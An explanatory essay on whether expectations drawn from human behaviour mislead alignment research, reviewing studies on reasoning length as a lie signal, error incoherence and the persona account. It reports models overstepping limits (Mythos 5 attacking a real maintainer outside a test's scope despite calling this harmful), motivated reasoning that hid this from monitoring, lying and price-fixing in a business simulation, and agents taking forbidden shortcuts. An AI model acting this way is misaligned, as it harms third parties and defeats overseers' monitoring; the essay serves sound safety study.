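Comparing one model's answers across conditions can reveal more than comparing it with people, because less changes between conditions. Llama 4 Scout answers differently as a player than as an adviser, which is enough to show that its role matters, even without human data, but not why. The next step would be to find the internal features that differ between the two roles and test whether changing them turns the adviser's answer into the player's.

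## When do expectations drawn from people mislead alignment researchers?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers often have to guess how a model will behave in an untested situation, and human behaviour is an obvious basis for those guesses. People take longer to lie than to tell the truth, so perhaps a lying model reasons for longer. Someone who calls an act wrong seems less likely to do it, so perhaps a model's answers to ethical questions show how it will act. People also seem to have aims that last from day to day, so a model that does harm may have a harmful aim. In 2026, researchers published evidence on all three ideas.

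### Does lying take effort?

A 2017 meta-analysis by Kristina Suchotzki and colleagues found that people take longer to answer when they lie than when they tell the truth. The usual explanation is that lying takes more effort, because a liar has to recall the truth, hold it back and choose something else to say, while an honest person only has to recall it.

*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of tokens in a model's reasoning as the counterpart of human response time. If lies take more tokens, a monitor could look for lies by counting tokens, without reading the reasoning. This would be useful because OpenAI's API hides its models' raw reasoning but reports its length, and because written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer.

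Researchers wrote 210 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some asked the model to apply a stated rule, some asked about facts, such as how most people define fraud, and the rest asked what somebody ought to do. Three open-weight reasoning models answered all the questions many times under three system prompts, which told them to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who speaks without regard for whether a statement is true. The third role is based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit.

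The models gave the right answer at least 99.9 percent of the time as truth-tellers and a wrong answer 96 to 98 percent of the time as liars. The table shows how often they were right in the third role, and the typical length of their reasoning as a multiple of its length when they told the truth.

| Model | Length when lying | Length when indifferent to truth | Right answers when indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
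| Gemma 4 e4b | 1.1 | 1.1 | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.1 | 4.0 | 41% |

The figures for the length of Gemma's reasoning leave out the runs in which it didn't reason at all, which made up 28 percent of its runs as a truth-teller and 6 percent of its runs as a liar.

All three models reasoned for longer when they lied, as Morales and colleagues had predicted. But indifference took more tokens than truth-telling in every model, and more than lying in Qwen. Morales and colleagues had expected indifference to take the fewest, because a speaker who doesn't care about the truth has no need to work it out.

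The failed prediction matters because it was the better test of the explanation. If the extra tokens came from holding back the truth, indifference should have needed few of them. The results fit at least two other explanations. The models may have needed extra tokens to work out what an unusual role required, or to reconcile the role with their training to be honest. Some of Qwen's reasoning was about whether the prompt was a test of its safety rules.

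The indifferent role was also a poor control. The user's message told the models to think carefully, which conflicts with not caring about the answer, and the models clearly interpreted the role in different ways. Random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time, but Gemma was right half as often as that and GPT-OSS three times as often.

A cleaner control would be to ask an honest model to pick a false option. It would have to find the right option and then choose another, all without lying. If this took as many tokens as playing a liar, the extra length would come from the steps in the task rather than from dishonesty.

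### Why long reasoning can't yet reveal a lie

In this experiment the models lied because the prompt told them to. A model that had learned in training to mislead users would not have to work out how to play an unfamiliar role, and might lie without any extra reasoning. However, longer reasoning may not be limited to instructed lies. Morales and colleagues cite a later version of Taylor and Bergen's work on deception, in which four models produced longer reasoning when they misrepresented their own actions without being told to deceive.

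Even so, a difference in average reasoning length doesn't show whether a particular answer is a lie. The experiment compared answers to the same question under different prompts, whereas a monitor has only one answer and no truthful version to compare it with. The reasoning could be long just because the question was hard. In the indifferent role, GPT-OSS mostly gave right answers even though its reasoning was typically twice as long as a truth-teller's, so a monitor that flagged long reasoning would probably have flagged many of those right answers.

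False alarms are a bigger problem when lies are rare. If 10 of a model's 1,000 answers are lies, a monitor that flags 90 percent of the lies and 10 percent of the honest answers will flag 9 lies and 99 honest answers, so only about 8 percent of its alarms will be correct. Nobody has yet shown that reasoning length can separate individual lies from honest answers even this well.

### Does a model act on its stated judgement?

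The link between what people say and what they do is weaker than it seems. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to the same places, more than 90 percent of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. The study shows that a survey can badly mispredict behaviour, but not that individuals contradicted themselves, because the person who replied may not have been the one who had served the couple.

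A security incident in July 2026 gave researchers a reason to check this link in models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

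Mythos 5 had written that its targets were part of the exercise. If it attacked because it mistakenly believed this, better evidence should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by going back to the moment before the attack. During long tasks, software replaces a model's working history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real.

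In some runs, they then let the model continue the task while another system simulated the responses, so nothing reached the real internet. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

After an average of about four edits that added information, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits.

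They also tried adding a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is worrying, but the prohibition changed its behaviour far more than facts about the victim did. People who refrain from harming a stranger usually do so once they know the facts, without needing to be told.

Five of the other six models compared, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, there was clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

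### Is it motivated reasoning?

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 may have engaged in "motivated reasoning", a term from psychology for reasoning towards a conclusion one wants. In an account of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic similarly describes "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers who use such assistants write these files too.

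The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and counted them in the models' answers. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, whereas random mistakes would have supported both conclusions.

However, the bias towards "simulated" could also come from training. If nearly every hacking exercise in a model's training was simulated, the model might treat the next one as simulated too, whether or not that helped it finish the task. The models also gave invalid justifications when the researchers asked about the maintainer separately, even though no attack depended on the answers. To test the two explanations, researchers could design a task that is easier if a person is real, perhaps because only a real person could grant permission. A model that favours convenient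 conclusions should then give bad arguments that the person is real, while a model that habitually assumes simulations should still label the person "simulated".

The models' words and conduct may also differ simply because the question mentions harm and the task doesn't. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may never have judged whether the attack was acceptable, so it wouldn't have been acting against its own judgement. A researcher could test this by asking the question in the middle of the task and then letting the model continue. If attacks became rare, inattention to harm would be as much of the problem as the model's values.

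These follow-up runs were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the runs they analysed, but it wrote more often that it might be in a test of its alignment, so it might not behave as well in real work.

The evidence shows that a developer can't establish how a model will act during a long task by interviewing it about right and wrong. Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough either. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in an earlier incident, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning made the behaviour look acceptable.

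### Does harmful behaviour come from a stable aim?

Alignment researchers often worry that a very capable AI will pursue the wrong goal consistently and skilfully. This picture of an agent with one settled goal comes more from *homo economicus* than from experiments on people, whose choices shift with wording and mood. Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked how well the picture fits language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). The title comes from co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.

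Their method separates systematic errors from random ones. Suppose that a user tells a shopping agent to spend exactly $100. One agent spends $120 every time, while another spends $80 half the time and $120 the other half. Both are always $20 off, but only the first has a consistent tendency to overspend. In symbols,

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance measures how much the results scatter around that average. The first agent has a squared bias of 400 and no variance, while the second has no bias and a variance of 400. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

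For multiple-choice questions they used a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ between two distributions:

$$\text{error}=D(y\,\|\,\bar f)+\mathbb{E}\left[D(\bar f\,\|\,f)\right]$$

Here $y$ assigns probability 1 to the right answer, $f$ contains the model's probabilities on a single run, and $\bar f$ is a kind of average of $f$ over many runs. The first term is the systematic error, and the second is the random error, averaged over runs.

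The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually running each at least 30 times. Errors were more random on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Harder questions take more reasoning, so this could have been an effect of difficulty. To check, the researchers split the answers to each science question into halves with longer and shorter reasoning. Errors in the longer half were more random, although accuracy was about the same. Errors were also more random in coding runs with more actions.

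Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced the random share in every model but Sonnet 4, so the results don't show that reasoning always makes a model erratic. Runs that happen to go on for a long time may be the ones in which the reasoning has gone wrong.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they became more random or stayed about as random as before. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

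### What the random share leaves out

A larger random share of error doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic overall. If its squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and its variance falls from 4 to 2, its total error falls from 10 to 3, but the random share, or error-incoherence, rises from 40 to 67 percent.

The measure can also miss a stable aim that a model pursues in varied ways. In the coding tasks, each program had to pass a set of tests. If a model fails a particular test with probability $p$, its average result is $p$ away from the target, so

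$$\text{bias}^2=p^2,\qquad \text{variance}=p(1-p),\qquad \text{random share}=\frac{p(1-p)}{p}=1-p$$

A saboteur that breaks exactly one of ten tests on every run, chosen at random, would make each test fail 10 percent of the time. The measure would therefore count 90 percent of the error as random, even though the saboteur's aim never changes.

The random share also depends on where the runs start. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. Counting these as one kind of failure gives a random share of $1-9/43$, or 79 percent. But when Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the model just before its attack, it attacked every time in the main experiment, which gives a random share of zero. Chance may have played a large role in whether the model reached that point and almost none in whether it then attacked.

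This doesn't undermine the comparison of longer and shorter reasoning on the same question, because the two halves had similar accuracy. It does limit what the results show about goals. The tasks had known right answers and, as Hägele and colleagues point out, little difference between what developers trained for and what they wanted. They warn that if developers train a model towards the wrong target, systematic error could dominate as the model gets better at hitting that target. The results therefore give developers reason to prepare for accidents, but not to rule out a model that fails in the same direction every time.

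### The case for expecting human-like behaviour

This doesn't mean that researchers should stop reasoning about models as if they were people. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, makes the most developed argument for reasoning this way. In their account, a model that learns to predict human text has to learn how a wide range of people and fictional characters behave. Post-training then selects and refines one character, called the Assistant, which is mostly what users interact with. The underlying network may be nothing like a person, but the Assistant can still have traits that people understand.

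The best evidence from Marks and colleagues concerns how training one behaviour can change others. Researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code that users had not asked for also began to express wishes to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common technically, but a character who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. When the researchers trained a model on the same code but changed the prompts to request insecure code, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act.

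Research on models' internal features also supports this. One study found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of broad misbehaviour and that was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found that a direction associated with the Assistant already existed before post-training, when it represented helpful, professional people.

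Developers can draw practical advice from this account that they might not get from a purely mechanical view. If a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt secret, training it to say it has no system prompt would reward a lie, and the account predicts that the model would then be more likely to lie elsewhere. Training it to say it can't discuss the prompt would avoid this.

### Objections to the persona account

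Models also do things that few people would. They have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, immediately after confirming the sum in its reasoning. Marks and colleagues reply that the network is trying to portray a sensible character but lacks the ability to do it well, like an author who gives a character a false belief by mistake. That may be correct, but it makes the account hard to refute, because almost any result will fit if human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the character and strange behaviour counts as a poor performance.

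A more basic disagreement is whether the network has any goals beyond those of the Assistant character. One view, which Marks and colleagues illustrate with a monster wearing a mask, is that the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only when that serves those aims. The opposite view is that the network is more like a simulator with no aims, and any goals belong to the character. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. If the first view were right, a researcher could understand the Assistant's personality perfectly and still be surprised by what the system did.

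Africa and Pfau's attempt to create a dishonest model is also a problem for the account. They trained a model on persuasive wrong answers, and it did not become generally dishonest. A defender could say that wrong guesses about a blogger's gender suggest a careless character rather than a lying one. But someone could just as easily have predicted the opposite, so the account's predictions depend heavily on deciding beforehand what the training implies about the character.

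Even if the account is right, researchers can't assume that any given human finding will apply to a model. The account implies only that a model will resemble some character, who may not be like the average participant in an economics experiment. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. People do this too, but a researcher who expected the model to act like a helpful assistant would have been wrong. Mythos 5's gap between what it said and what it did also resembles human behaviour. The account would have helped to predict that gap only if it had specified in advance whether the Assistant was the kind of character who acts on its principles.

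### Checks to make before borrowing a human finding

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to change customers' billing records without a person approving each change. It plans to ask the agent 200 questions about which shortcuts are acceptable and grant access if the answers are good. The plan is modelled on job interviews, where an applicant who can explain why a shortcut is wrong seems less likely to take it.

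The company should first check how strong the finding is in people. LaPiere's study of hotels shows that the link between what people say and what they do can be weak. Employers rarely rely on an interview alone. They also check references and limit what new staff can do. So even if an agent behaved exactly like a person, answering questions well would not be enough reason to give it unsupervised access.

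The company should then ask what makes the finding hold in people and whether that is also true of the agent. An employee remembers the interview and may lose the job for breaking a promise made in it, but an agent that starts each billing job in a new conversation has no memory of the interview. The persona account still gives a reason to expect consistency, since the same character would answer the questions and do the work. The AISI experiments give a reason to doubt it. The company needs to test whether the agent is consistent, because it can't settle the question by argument.

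The test should match the work that the agent will do. The company builds 200 simulated billing jobs, each with a forbidden shortcut that would save time. For each job, it asks one copy of the agent whether the shortcut is acceptable and has another copy do the job. Suppose these are the results:

| Agent's answer when asked | Jobs | Shortcuts taken |
|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable | 190 | 38 (20%) |
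| Acceptable | 10 | 5 (50%) |

Of the 43 shortcuts, 38 (88 percent) came in jobs where the agent had called the shortcut unacceptable, so an interview would have given the company false confidence about those jobs. The agent's answers still carry some information, because shortcuts were two and a half times as common where it had approved of them.

Before acting on these numbers, the company should test other explanations for them. The agent might have behaved well in some jobs because it suspected a test, so the company compares the runs whose reasoning mentions a test with the rest. The agent might also have taken shortcuts because nothing in the job reminded it of the rules. To check this, the company repeats the 200 jobs and asks the agent whether the shortcut is acceptable just before it could take it. If shortcuts fall from 43 to 12, the question is more useful as a reminder during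 the work than as an interview beforehand.

The agent still took 12 shortcuts in 200 simulated jobs, a rate of 6 percent. If it took shortcuts at the same rate in real jobs, the company could expect about 60 a day at 1,000 jobs a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a shortcut can damage. The company lets the agent make changes that staff can easily reverse, keeps human approval for refunds and deletions, and reruns the 200 simulated jobs whenever it switches models.
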